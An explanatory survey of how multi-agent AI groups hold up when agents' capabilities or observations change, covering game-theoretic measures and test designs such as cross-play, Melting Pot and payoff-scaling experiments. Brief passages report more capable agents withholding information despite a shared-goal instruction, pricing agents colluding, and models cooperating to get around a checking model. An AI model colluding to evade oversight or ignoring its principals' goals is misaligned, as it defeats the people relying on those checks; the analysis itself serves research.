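# Robustness of Multi-Agent AI Systems to Changes in Agent Capability and Observation

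## What it means for group behaviour to survive a change in the agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, or agents, that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Examples include robots that share a warehouse and chatbots that work on the same codebase. Some agents are trained together by trial and error, a method called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Others are language-model agents, which are language models that act through messages, tools or game moves. Developers tune and test a group with agents that have certain abilities and observe certain things, and these conditions later change. A group is robust to a change if its joint behaviour holds up afterwards. This matters in practice because agents may come to interact with one another more than people interact with each other or with agents, which Anthropic considers plausible in *Patterns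 and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

Suppose a firm runs ten language-model agents, each holding information that the others need for their tasks. In testing they share it freely. Then the firm replaces the underlying model with a newer one, or removes the scoreboard that showed the agents one another's progress. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a similar experiment. The agents played for twenty rounds, could share information at no cost, and were all instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3-mini finished about half as many tasks as a scripted group that always asks for information, always answers requests and submits tasks immediately. Ten copies of o3, the more capable model, finished 17% as many as the scripted group.

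One pair of models doesn't establish a trend, and replacing agents with newer models can also help. A LessWrong post on Anthropic's research, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, reports that the company's Mythos 5 model coordinates far better than its predecessors in a few scenarios. But the o3 result shows that a good test of the old group can be poor evidence about the new one, even when the new members are smarter and the task is the same.

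### The interaction regime

To say what changed in such a case, we need a list of everything that originally shaped the group's behaviour. This list, called the interaction regime, consists of who the agents are, what they can do, what they see and what earns them a payoff.

The partially observable stochastic game is game theory's standard model of several agents acting in an environment they cannot observe directly. Barfuss and Mann (2021) describe its parts in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*. There are N agents, and at each moment the environment is in some state. Each agent has an observation function, which gives the probability of each possible observation in each true state. All agents choose their actions at the same time. The combination of actions determines how likely each next state is, and a reward function gives each agent a payoff based on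 the old state, the actions and the new state.

Agents' observations can include or omit the other agents' actions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a feature of the environment, so what the agents see of one another is part of the regime, just as their sensors are. Payoff functions may also be shared or differ between agents.

Let c stand for the agents' capability and o for their observation conditions. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it has seen, and the joint policy p is the collection of all the agents' policies. Collective welfare, W(p; c, o), is the sum of the agents' expected payoffs when they follow p under c and o, or the group's score if they share one.

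### Shared and divided interests

Whether a change does harm depends heavily on the agents' objectives. In a common-interest task, all the agents gain from the same outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies this strictly, so two agents who both want a prize that only one can win do not have a common interest, while two members of a team that wins or loses together do. A simple example of a common-interest task is two drivers meeting on a road. Each gets 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise.

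Having everyone drive on the left or everyone drive on the right are both equilibria. An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. Neither rule is better than the other, so two drivers with good habits can still crash if they follow different rules.

In a mixed-motive task, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The stag hunt has the same choices but a lower reward for defecting against a cooperator. The table gives an agent's payoff in each game.

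| Game and own choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: defect | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent scores more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, and it gives the agents 2 points in total, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt, each agent does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

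The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all agents, including those who contributed nothing. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses ten agents who start with 10 tokens each, and a multiplier of 3. An agent's payoff is what it keeps plus 3/10 of the total contributed. Each agent ends the first round with 30 tokens if all ten contribute everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. If nine contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the holdout ends with 37 tokens, its own 10 plus 27 from the pot. Each token contributed costs its owner a net 0.7 tokens but earns the group as a whole a net 2.

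The temptation to withhold money depends on the number of players and the multiplier. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) uses a two-player version in which each player has $100 and the multiplier is 1.3. A player loses only 35 cents on each dollar contributed, but cooperation can increase the pair's money by at most 30%, compared with 200% in the ten-agent game. A group that contributes in one of these games may therefore not contribute in the other.

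The equilibrium also does not determine what a given group will do. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a contribution game with 20 tokens, played by groups of identical models with no communication and no manager. The cooperation rate was 100% for Claude, 96% for Gemini, 64% for DeepSeek and 0% for Qwen. Gemini still contributed more than Claude on average, 12 tokens to 10. A group that cooperates more often than another can therefore have lower collective welfare.

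### Frozen loss and adapted loss

Suppose that capability goes from c to c′ and observation from o to o′ (one of them may stay as it was). The harm depends on whether the agents keep their old policy or find a new one, p′, and there is a measure for each case:

frozen loss = W(p; c, o) − W(p; c′, o′)

adapted loss = W(p; c, o) − W(p′; c′, o′)

A positive number means the change made the group do worse, and a negative number means it made the group do better. In a frozen test, the agents keep their old policies under the new conditions. In an adapted test, they may first learn or reason their way to new behaviour.

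The two losses can have opposite signs. Suppose two agents repeatedly play a game that is a prisoner's dilemma half the time and a stag hunt the other half, with the payoffs in the table. If they can tell the games apart, they may settle on defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the stag hunt. Each then averages 2 points, and W is 4. If their sensors then fail and each agent gets its own random signal about which game it is in, the old policy makes each agent cooperate at random half the time. Each agent's average falls to 1.625 and W falls to 3.25, so the frozen loss is 0.75.

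The outcome can change if the same agents have time to learn. Because they cannot tell the two games apart, they effectively play the average of the two, in which defecting against a cooperator earns 2.5 and cooperating with one earns 3. Always cooperating is therefore now an equilibrium. If the agents find it, W rises to 6 and the adapted loss is −2, meaning they do better than they did when they could tell the games apart.

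Barfuss and Mann found this pattern in simulated reinforcement learners, using their own payoffs. A little noise lowered the learners' rewards, because they kept the policy that suits clear observation and sometimes defected when the game was a stag hunt. Above a critical level of noise, mutual cooperation became stable, though mutual defection remained stable too. Learners who reached mutual cooperation earned more than they had under perfect observation. In the worked example, a pair that ended up in mutual defection would have a W of 2 and an adapted loss of +2. The adapted loss therefore depends on how the agents learn and where they start, as well as on the change itself.

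The signs can also be reversed, when agents keep a habit at first and later abandon it. For example, training might leave ten agents with a fixed habit of putting all their tokens into the common pot. With 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 3, W is 300. An upgrade then gives each agent 12 tokens by making it more productive, and also makes it better at working out its own best reply. While the habit lasts, W is 360 and the frozen loss is −60. Once the agents reason about the game, each finds that it gains 8.4 tokens by keeping its 12. If they all do so, W drops to 120 and the adapted loss is 180. A tester who ran only the frozen test would have judged the upgrade an improvement.

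There are degrees of adaptation between these two tests. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four. A policy may be used unchanged in new conditions, be given information about the new task or partners without any update to its parameters, be trained further, or, at the extreme, be fully retrained. Hu and colleagues do not count success after full retraining as evidence that the original policy was adaptable. They also criticise work on "robustness" for often failing to specify what the disturbance affects, such as observations, partners or rewards.

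The distinction between frozen and adapted tests is less clear for language-model agents. Their parameters can stay fixed while they read about the new circumstances and reason their way to different behaviour, which makes the test an adapted one in the sense above. When a developer replaces the model, the old policy is gone and cannot be frozen. The agents' ability changes along with their disposition to share, contribute or keep a promise, so comparing the groups before and after the replacement cannot by itself separate the effects of the two changes.

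### What can change

A capability change alters what an agent can do, learn, remember or work out, but not its task. The simplest kind affects the actions an agent can take, as when a robot gets a faster motor or a language-model agent gets a new tool. This can change the results of the old policy directly, so a frozen test, which holds the policy fixed, will detect it. Better learning or reasoning instead affects results through the new policies that the agents find, so a frozen test will necessarily miss it.

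Memory is the third kind. In a single-agent example from Barfuss and Mann, the agent earns its reward by moving back and forth between two places, and its sensor gives no information about where it is. Without memory, it can do no better than act at random, which earns an average reward of zero. An agent that remembers its own last action learns to alternate and earns the maximum of 1 with the same sensor.

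A change may affect every agent or only some. In the mixture of prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt, if only one agent loses the ability to observe which game is being played, then in one equilibrium the blind agent always cooperates and the sighted one defects whenever the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The sighted agent averages 3.5 points and the blind one 1.5. Welfare W, the sum of their payoffs, rises from 4 to 5, even though the blind agent loses half a point. Barfuss and Mann's learners reached the same unequal outcome when only one of them had noisy observations.

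"Observation change" has three meanings, and they need to be kept apart:

- A change in what agents see of the world. A camera gets worse, or two different states start to look the same.
- A change in what agents see of one another: actions, scores, messages, identities. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* compares anonymous with public behaviour in its public goods game, for instance. Under imperfect monitoring, agents get only a noisy signal of what the others did.
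- A change in whether agents believe that someone is watching them, such as a tester or an overseer. Their view of the task and of one another may be exactly as before. What differs is what they expect to follow from their actions.

The last two can easily occur together. If contributions become public, each agent sees more of the others and knows that they see more of it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

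Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether people intend them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. To demonstrate it, they trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions. One learned to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. Base models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Because the experimenters chose conflicting conventions, the 77.5% failure rate is little guide to how often this would happen on real roads. The experiment does show that training meant to make each agent a better driver can cause two agents with the same goal to fail.

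Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive task that could be better for some agent without being worse for another, whether or not any agent is hostile. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counts, and so does a fishery that its users have emptied. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models manage shared resources such as fish stocks and pastures, even the most advanced models that Hammond and colleagues cite sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

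They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but conflict and collusion may get worse because they stem from the agents' goals. The o3 result seems at odds with this, because all ten agents were instructed to pursue a shared goal, yet the more capable model did worse. One way to reconcile the two is to argue that the task was not truly a common-interest one. Agents gained nothing by sending information, so they shared the goal only to the extent that they adopted the instruction as their own.

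Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and the studies that Hammond and colleagues describe found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers. Collective welfare as defined above counts only the agents' own payoffs, so it leaves out the motorists who pay the higher price. If two pricing agents kept overcharging through every upgrade and every loss of data, their frozen loss and adapted loss would be near zero, and they would be robust in the full technical sense. A regulator would hope that such collusion broke down when the agents changed, as would a developer who uses one model to check another's work, since this oversight relies on the two models not cooperating to get around it.

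## How sensitivity to capability and observation is tested

Frozen loss and adapted loss are each the difference between two measurements, so the experimenter has to make sure that nothing else changed between them. Hu and colleagues want every test to specify what changes, when it changes, how much the agents may adapt, and what counts as success. Some designs change the agents' own abilities or observations, while others change their partners or deliberately break part of the system.

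### Changing one condition, then two

In a one-factor sweep, the experimenter varies one condition in steps, keeps everything else fixed and records the score at each step. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) does this in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks must divide the work in a tight kitchen without blocking each other. It disturbs one agent's partner by a growing amount, δ, and divides each score by the score at δ = 0. Unlike a single before-and-after comparison, the resulting curve shows where performance starts to fall and how steeply.

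Dividing scores by the baseline makes training methods easier to compare, but it hides the baseline scores themselves. A method that falls from 100 points to 60 looks worse than one that falls from 20 to 18, although it still scores more than three times as high. In the *Overcooked* experiment, the risk-averse method that remained effective under disturbance also beat a competing method when its partner was undisturbed, so a low baseline did not inflate its result.

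Varying capability and observation separately can miss what happens when both change. A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen capability and observation levels. The welfare figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Old observations | New observations |
|---|---|---|
| Old capability | 80 | 70 |
| New capability | 60 | 20 |

The capability change alone costs 20 points and the observation change alone costs 10. If the two effects simply added up, welfare after both changes would be 50. It is actually 20. The difference is called the interaction:

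W(c′, o′) − W(c′, o) − W(c, o′) + W(c, o) = 20 − 60 − 70 + 80 = −30

Warehouse robots could produce numbers like these. Faster robots collide a little more often, and so do robots with blurred cameras, but fast robots with blurred cameras have no time to correct their mistakes. Varying speed and camera blur separately would produce the 60 and the 70 but miss the 20, which requires changing both at once.

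Factorial designs require many runs, because ten conditions with two settings each make 1,024 combinations. Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. An interaction combines four noisy averages and a main effect combines two, so estimating an interaction equally precisely takes twice as many runs per combination. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how features of the environment affect language models' behaviour, treats its factors as independent partly for this reason. It also argues that many interactions would average out across models and environments, and that they are probably smaller than the main effects. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe a typical model. It is less reassuring to a developer who will deploy one group of agents in one environment, because the interactions would not average out there.

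*EO-Agents* (2026) uses a factorial design to test a team of three agents. One agent filters pairs of datasets, another uses them to write research hypotheses about Earth observation, and a third judges the hypotheses. Each role runs on either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which makes eight teams. The test also varies what the judge observes, which is either the information about the datasets or only the text of the hypothesis. Because the judge's model varies separately from the other agents' models, the test can check whether a higher score comes from better hypotheses or from a more generous judge. Upgrading all three agents together could not separate these two explanations.

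### Pairing agents that have never met

A cross-play matrix tests whether agents can work with partners they did not train with. The experimenter trains several pairs separately, usually with the same algorithm but different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in training. The first member of pair i then plays with the second member of pair j, and their average score goes in row i and column j. Only the diagonal entries are scores of agents that trained together. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the standard measure, the average on the diagonal minus the average off it. A large difference suggests that the pairs rely on arbitrary conventions.

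Suppose four pairs of drivers train separately, and two pairs learn to drive on the left and two on the right. Each driver scores a perfect 1 with its own partner, so testing each pair alone would not reveal a problem. But only four of the 12 pairings of strangers match drivers with the same rule, so the off-diagonal average is 1/3 and the gap is 2/3.

A gap of zero can be misleading too. If some detail of the code makes agents go left in every training run, agents from different seeds coordinate and the gap disappears, but they would still crash into agents from another laboratory whose code makes them go right. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* therefore pairs agents from different implementations of the same algorithm. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) adds another check, which Lucas and Allen proposed in 2022. It pairs the agents with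 40 partners from four ordinary training methods, none of which prepares agents to meet strangers. The weakness of this score is that it depends on which partners the tester picks and how competent they are.

Even a real gap has two possible causes. The partners' conventions may clash, or a stranger's habits may lead an agent into situations that it never met in training and handles badly. *OvercookedV2* (2025) separates the two by training one set of ten agents as usual and another set from extra starting positions taken from games between strangers. The second set practises the unfamiliar situations but never trains with strangers, so it cannot agree on a convention with them. If the extra practice closes the gap, unfamiliar situations were the cause.

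### Held-out partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes Melting Pot, a test suite for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each test scenario combines a "substrate", the map and rules of a game, with a "background population" of agents that the tester has trained beforehand. Developers may train their own agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents first meet the background population in the test and cannot be retrained during it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the test isolates the ability to deal with unfamiliar individuals because the substrate is already familiar.

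The original suite has 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios, which come in three modes. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, and the scenario usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and often have to adapt to the other agents' conventions. Universalisation mode fills every place with copies of one agent from the group, which exposes hidden specialisation. In a chemistry game, one algorithm's agents did well in training and with unfamiliar agents but badly in this mode, because some of them had learned roles that depended on other agents filling different ones.

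Melting Pot also shows that training scores can mislead. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on the group's average reward and others on their own reward. In a stag hunt, two of the algorithms scored about the same in training under either scheme, but the versions trained on group reward did much worse in the test scenarios, closer to agents acting at random. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. However, in a game where somebody has to clean a river so that berries will grow, only agents trained on group reward did significantly better than random.

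The main Melting Pot score averages the rewards of the agents under test and leaves out the background population, so a group could raise its score at the background agents' expense. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the background agents' rewards separately, and assessing collective welfare requires both figures. To study a capability change with this suite, a tester would have to run the old and new agents against the same background population, because a single low score shows only that the group copes badly with unfamiliar agents.

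The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same approach to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five text-based settings, including price haggling, a labour strike and an alliance between two villages. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents in new scenarios with unfamiliar partners.

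Every agent in the contest used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and instructions. No agent could win because it had a better model, but the contest also could not show how cooperation changes when the model improves.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum. Only five agents did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. Scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points each. Smith and colleagues ranked the agents with Elo ratings, which score players by whom they beat, and with three other methods. The same three agents ranked highest under all four methods.

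Some participants reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice phase. The low average may therefore reflect overfitting to the public scenarios, and it is based on only 14 held-out scenarios. Gemma 2 was a small model chosen partly for its price, so the score is poor evidence of what current models can do.

### Searching for the worst partner

A fixed set of unfamiliar agents may not include the most damaging one. In a best-response search, the tester freezes the team's policies and trains a new agent to earn as much reward as it can at the team's expense. *Learning to Contest* (2026) does this with teams of six over five seeds. A lone free-rider scored between 1.13 and 1.60 on the experiment's measure of free-riding. With two or more defectors, the score fell towards 1.0 because there were fewer cooperators to exploit. Testing only large coalitions would therefore have missed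 the worst case.

Finding a harmful partner proves that the team has a weakness, but a weak search can miss such partners. In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiters" directly on individual test scenarios to estimate the best achievable score, yet in some competitive games, agents that had never seen the scenario outscored them. The exploiters faced strong opponents from the start and never learned to beat them, while the other agents had improved gradually alongside opponents of their own level.

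The search also needs limits on which partners it may consider, because every team would fail a test against all adaptive partners. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. For example, one partner might cooperate with an agent that always plays left, but stop forever once the agent plays right. Another might do the same with the sides reversed. The agent can't tell them apart before its first move, and whichever side it chooses, it would permanently lose the cooperation of one of them.

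### Scripts and injected faults

When two agents fail to exchange information, a tester can find out which one failed by replacing one of them with a script. The group score alone does not show this. The replies are at fault if the group still does badly when a script makes every request clearly and on time, or if it recovers when a script answers every request. Yadav and colleagues script one side of the exchange in their information-sharing task.

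*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) starts with a conventional simulation in which every agent follows fixed rules, then gives one local decision to a language model. The two versions differ only in that decision, so the experimenters can trace a misclassification or a missing tool call to the language model. They also check that the model can do its local task before they study its effect on the whole population, because they might otherwise mistake a simple misreading for a change in group behaviour.

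A script is also a new and unusually reliable partner. A model that withholds information because its peers never reply may start sharing when a script answers every time. The experiment would then show that the model can cooperate with the script, but not that it will cooperate with copies of itself.

Fault injection leaves the agents unchanged and disrupts their connections. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can disrupt messages between agents, calls to the language model and calls to other software. It records paired logs of the disrupted and undisrupted runs. The current version does not yet cover faults in memory or coordination, and developers have to compare the logs themselves. Language models can respond differently to identical input, so two logs may differ even without a fault. A tester can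 first repeat the undisrupted run several times to measure this variation.

Lost messages are a reasonable way to simulate a change in what agents observe, and failed model calls are a reasonable way to simulate a loss of capability. Neither simulates an upgrade, so a group that tolerates these failures may still stop cooperating when its agents become more capable.

### A change that should do nothing

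All of these designs compare the group's behaviour before and after a change. To interpret the difference, we need to know how much behaviour moves when nothing important has changed. We can measure this in a game by multiplying every payoff by the same positive number. This changes only the units, so every best reply and every equilibrium stays the same. For example, if defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3, multiplying by ten makes them 40 and 30, and defecting is still better.

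*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested how the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt affect cooperation. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma as suspects under interrogation. If both cooperated, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, it got 0 and its partner got 10. The experiment multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and used prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each agent's prompt also described it as cooperative or selfish. The full experiment had 12,000 pairs of agents across six models. The main results cover 10,000 pairs across five models, because the sixth was a preview version that its provider could change.

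Cooperation moved in every model. The table shows the lowest and highest average cooperation rates across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

The highest and lowest of ten averages will differ even if scale has no effect. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how large the differences would be by chance, and the shuffled labels rarely or never gave differences as large as those observed. When they repeated four of the conditions for Gemini, its cooperation rate changed by at most 3.8 percentage points. Writing the penalties with an extra decimal place changed it by about 1 point, while making them ten times larger changed it by about 10 points.

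The models responded differently to the size of the penalties. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Averaging the five models shrinks the range to 15 points, and the average describes none of them well. The instructions also had a strange effect at the two smallest scales, where all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish than when told that they were cooperative. This reversed at larger scales for Claude and Gemini, but not for Qwen and Grok.

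The prediction of no change assumes that the stated penalties are the agent's whole utility and that its choices don't depend on how the numbers look. Han and colleagues suggest several reasons why this may fail, including that the story and the personality line don't grow with the penalties, and that models may process small decimals differently from whole numbers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The prediction also doesn't hold for every group that learns. In evolutionary models where players imitate more successful ones with some randomness, larger payoffs make them copy success more reliably and defection spreads, whereas the pooled language models shifted away from defection.

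An effect credited to capability or observation may hold only for the payoffs used in the test. Suppose a firm replaces Gemini with Grok. At the payoff scale where Grok cooperated least, it cooperated at least 41 percentage points less often than Gemini. At the scale where Grok cooperated most, it cooperated at least 3 points more often than Gemini. The same replacement can therefore appear to reduce cooperation sharply or increase it slightly, depending on the units. Using the same payoffs before and after the replacement makes the comparison fair, but doesn't show that the result holds for other payoffs.

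Changing what agents observe through the prompt creates a similar problem. Telling agents that their partners can see their scores gives them information, but the added sentence could itself affect their behavior. A good control would add a sentence of similar length with no useful information. The tester would also repeat the comparison at several payoff scales and with several wordings. The tester can attribute an effect to the information if it keeps the same direction throughout and is clearly larger than the effects of irrelevant changes. An 8-point change in cooperation at a single payoff scale is weak evidence, since the steadiest model in the table changed by that much when only the units changed.

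### Other explanations for a difference

Researchers often rank models by a general score and look for a trend in cooperation, but the score may not measure the relevant ability. Arena rankings, for example, are based on people's votes for the better of two answers, which are weak evidence of whether a model can predict what another agent will do. *Propensity Inference* sorted models into four groups by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, as estimated by the research organisation METR. It found no strong trend with capability in how much strategic features of a situation explain a model's behaviour, and a check using the Epoch Capabilities Index gave the same result. This makes the result less likely to be an accident of one benchmark, though both measures could still miss the abilities that matter in a group.

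Replacing one model with another changes both training and ability, but some experiments can separate the two. Han and colleagues propose comparing an open-weight model before and after instruction training to isolate the effect of that training. A tester can isolate ability by keeping the model fixed and varying its memory, tools or reasoning time. These changes are smaller than replacing the model, but their effects are much easier to interpret.

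Large experiments can also contain few independent cases. Han and colleagues' main results cover 200,000 decisions, but the two players in a game affect each other and each round depends on the last, so the statistical analysis treats each whole game as one unit. Even counting games overstates the evidence for a claim about language models in general, because there are only five models. In one analysis, removing Grok made the shared effect of payoff scale statistically insignificant, although each remaining model still responded in its own way. Small samples of models can also show perfect trends by chance. If cooperation were unrelated to capability, ranking three models by capability would still put their cooperation rates in perfectly rising or falling order one time in three. For five models, the chance is one in 60.

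Reinforcement learning results also depend on the random seed. Leibo and colleagues trained each version of their algorithms only once per game, so a difference in a single game could be due to chance. Their comparisons across many games are more reliable.

Prompt wording can undermine comparisons that look well controlled. In the payoff-scaling experiment, the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but asked the agents to maximise a reward, an error from the published templates. Han and colleagues kept the error to stay consistent with the earlier protocol. Payoff scales can still be validly compared within each language, but a difference between Arabic and English could come from the language or from the error.

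Finally, many experiments use copies of one model for every agent in the group. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B. Pairs of agents chose among foraging sites, where larger rewards came with a greater risk of attack. Without special instructions, the copies' risk-taking varied only about half as much as people's, so the experimenters assigned them cautious, neutral or bold personalities. Partners then moved towards each other's choices, as human partners do.

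People and agents reached the compromise differently. People responded to their partner's latest move and to how far apart they were, while the agents responded only weakly to the distance and not detectably to the move. Hiding each partner's latest move would therefore probably disturb the human pairs more than these agents, even though the two groups reached similar outcomes. Because group outcomes alone would not have predicted this, testers need to record both the group's score and how agents respond to one another from round to round.

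### Measuring properties instead of playing more games

Several problems with the prisoner's dilemma are reasons to use it less often with language models. The game is so famous that their training data almost certainly discusses it, and small changes in framing can change how they play. A model may also cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, and a tester could mistake this for a safe disposition. More realistic scenarios don't solve the problem, because they make it harder to tell whether a model failed because it was unwilling to cooperate or because it reasoned poorly.

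Tests can instead measure properties of the agents themselves, which might include whether an agent accepts a loss to help others, predicts what they will do, keeps its promises, follows norms or looks for deals that benefit everyone. This requires measuring how strongly an agent has a property, using many different tasks so that the result doesn't depend on one scenario, and finding out how the property affects outcomes when agents interact. A developer could then check a new model for the properties that matter before putting it in a group. It also helps to separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do, because a model that becomes better at deceiving others has not necessarily become more inclined to deceive them.

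The weakness of this approach is that the list of properties may be wrong or incomplete. An agent may also keep its promises in one group and break them in another, in which case the property depends on the group as well as the agent.

Simple games are still useful for this reason and others. Their payoffs are explicit, so a tester can calculate collective welfare exactly. They are also cheap to run, and Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their study. Most importantly, theory sometimes predicts exactly what should happen in them. In a realistic negotiation, larger sums may be a good reason to act differently, so nobody could have recognised the effect of payoff scale as an anomaly. Games can also check the property measurements. If a model scores well on keeping promises and predicting others, a tester can forecast how a group of such models will play, then run the game. A wrong forecast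 would show that the list of properties was incomplete, or that the property changes depending on which other agents are present.

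## Trained teams whose members change in ability

Reinforcement learning fits each agent to the teammates it practised with, so a team can depend on exactly how fast, strong or accurate its members are. Suppose two warehouse robots learn to lift shelves together, and the second always arrives three seconds after the first. The first robot can learn to wait three seconds and then lift, without checking where the second is. This works until someone changes the second robot's motor. If the new motor is faster, the second robot wastes time waiting for the lift, and if it is slower, the first robot lifts alone and the shelf tips over.

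In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues blame this mainly on centralised training, in which the learning algorithm uses every agent's observations and actions, although each agent must later act on its own observations alone. Agents trained this way can learn to expect certain actions from their teammates instead of watching what they do. Hu, Hady and colleagues point out in their survey that the methods also typically assume a fixed set of agents.

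A new teammate may differ from the old one in ability or only in its habits. In simple cases, theorems bound how much harm a difference in ability can do.

### How much a change in ability can cost

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent i a capability vector, cᵢ. This is a list of d numbers that add up to 1 and describe skills such as speed or accuracy. Each agent also has an influence weight, aᵢ, which is its share of the team's effect on the environment. The influence weights add up to 1 too. In the basic model, the team's reward in state s is

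R(s) = Σ aᵢ (cᵢ · w(s))

Here w(s) lists how much each skill is worth in that state, and the dot means multiplying each skill by its worth and adding the results. Capabilities affect the probability of each next state in the same linear way. The team's prospects therefore depend only on its weighted average capability. If the influence weights stay the same, we can measure a capability change by Ψ, the largest change in that average for any one skill.

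Theorem 2 covers a team that keeps its old policy after its capabilities change. It compares the old policy's value, V, with V*, the value of the best policy for the new team:

V*(new team) − V(old policy, new team) ≤ 2(s_max + γ d V_mid) Ψ / (γ(1 − γ))

The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term s_max is the largest total worth of the skills in any state, and it accounts for the effect of capability on rewards. V_mid is half the highest value that the old team could achieve from any state, and it is included because capability can also change which states the team reaches.

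The left side equals the frozen loss minus the adapted loss if the old policy was the best policy for the old team and the adapted team finds the best policy for the new team. The proof also limits each of these losses to half the right side.

For example, suppose two robots with equal influence work together at either a loading station or a sorting station. At each step, they receive a reward equal to their average ability at that station's job, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. They start at the loading station and can change stations after each step. Robot A has abilities of 0.8 for loading and 0.2 for sorting, and robot B has 0.4 and 0.6. Their averages are 0.6 for loading and 0.4 for sorting, so they do best to stay at the loading station, where their total discounted reward is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

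An engineer then refits robot A for sorting, which changes its capabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. If the robots keep loading, they earn 0.4 per step, worth 4 in total. The best new policy is to move to the sorting station after the first step, which is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.8. The frozen loss is 2 and the adapted loss is 0.2, so the old policy is worth 1.8 less than the best new one.

The average changed by 0.2, so Ψ = 0.2 in Theorem 2, and s_max = 1. The refit doesn't affect how the robots move between stations, so the V_mid term drops out. The limit is therefore 2 × 0.2/0.09 = 4.4, which is more than twice the true loss in reward but still informative. If we didn't know that movement was unaffected, we would have to keep the V_mid term, and the limit would rise to 28.4, which is uninformative because no team could earn more than 10 in this task.

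Theorem 5 covers agents that misjudge the team's capabilities. If every skill estimate is within ε of the true value, the limit in Theorem 2 holds with ε in place of Ψ. The proof treats the team the agents believe they have as the old team and the real team as the new one. The proof also shows that mistakes can cancel out in this model. If the robots overestimate A's loading ability and underestimate B's by the same amount, they still estimate the average correctly and choose the right station, although in a real warehouse the weaker robot might still end up with the heavier box.

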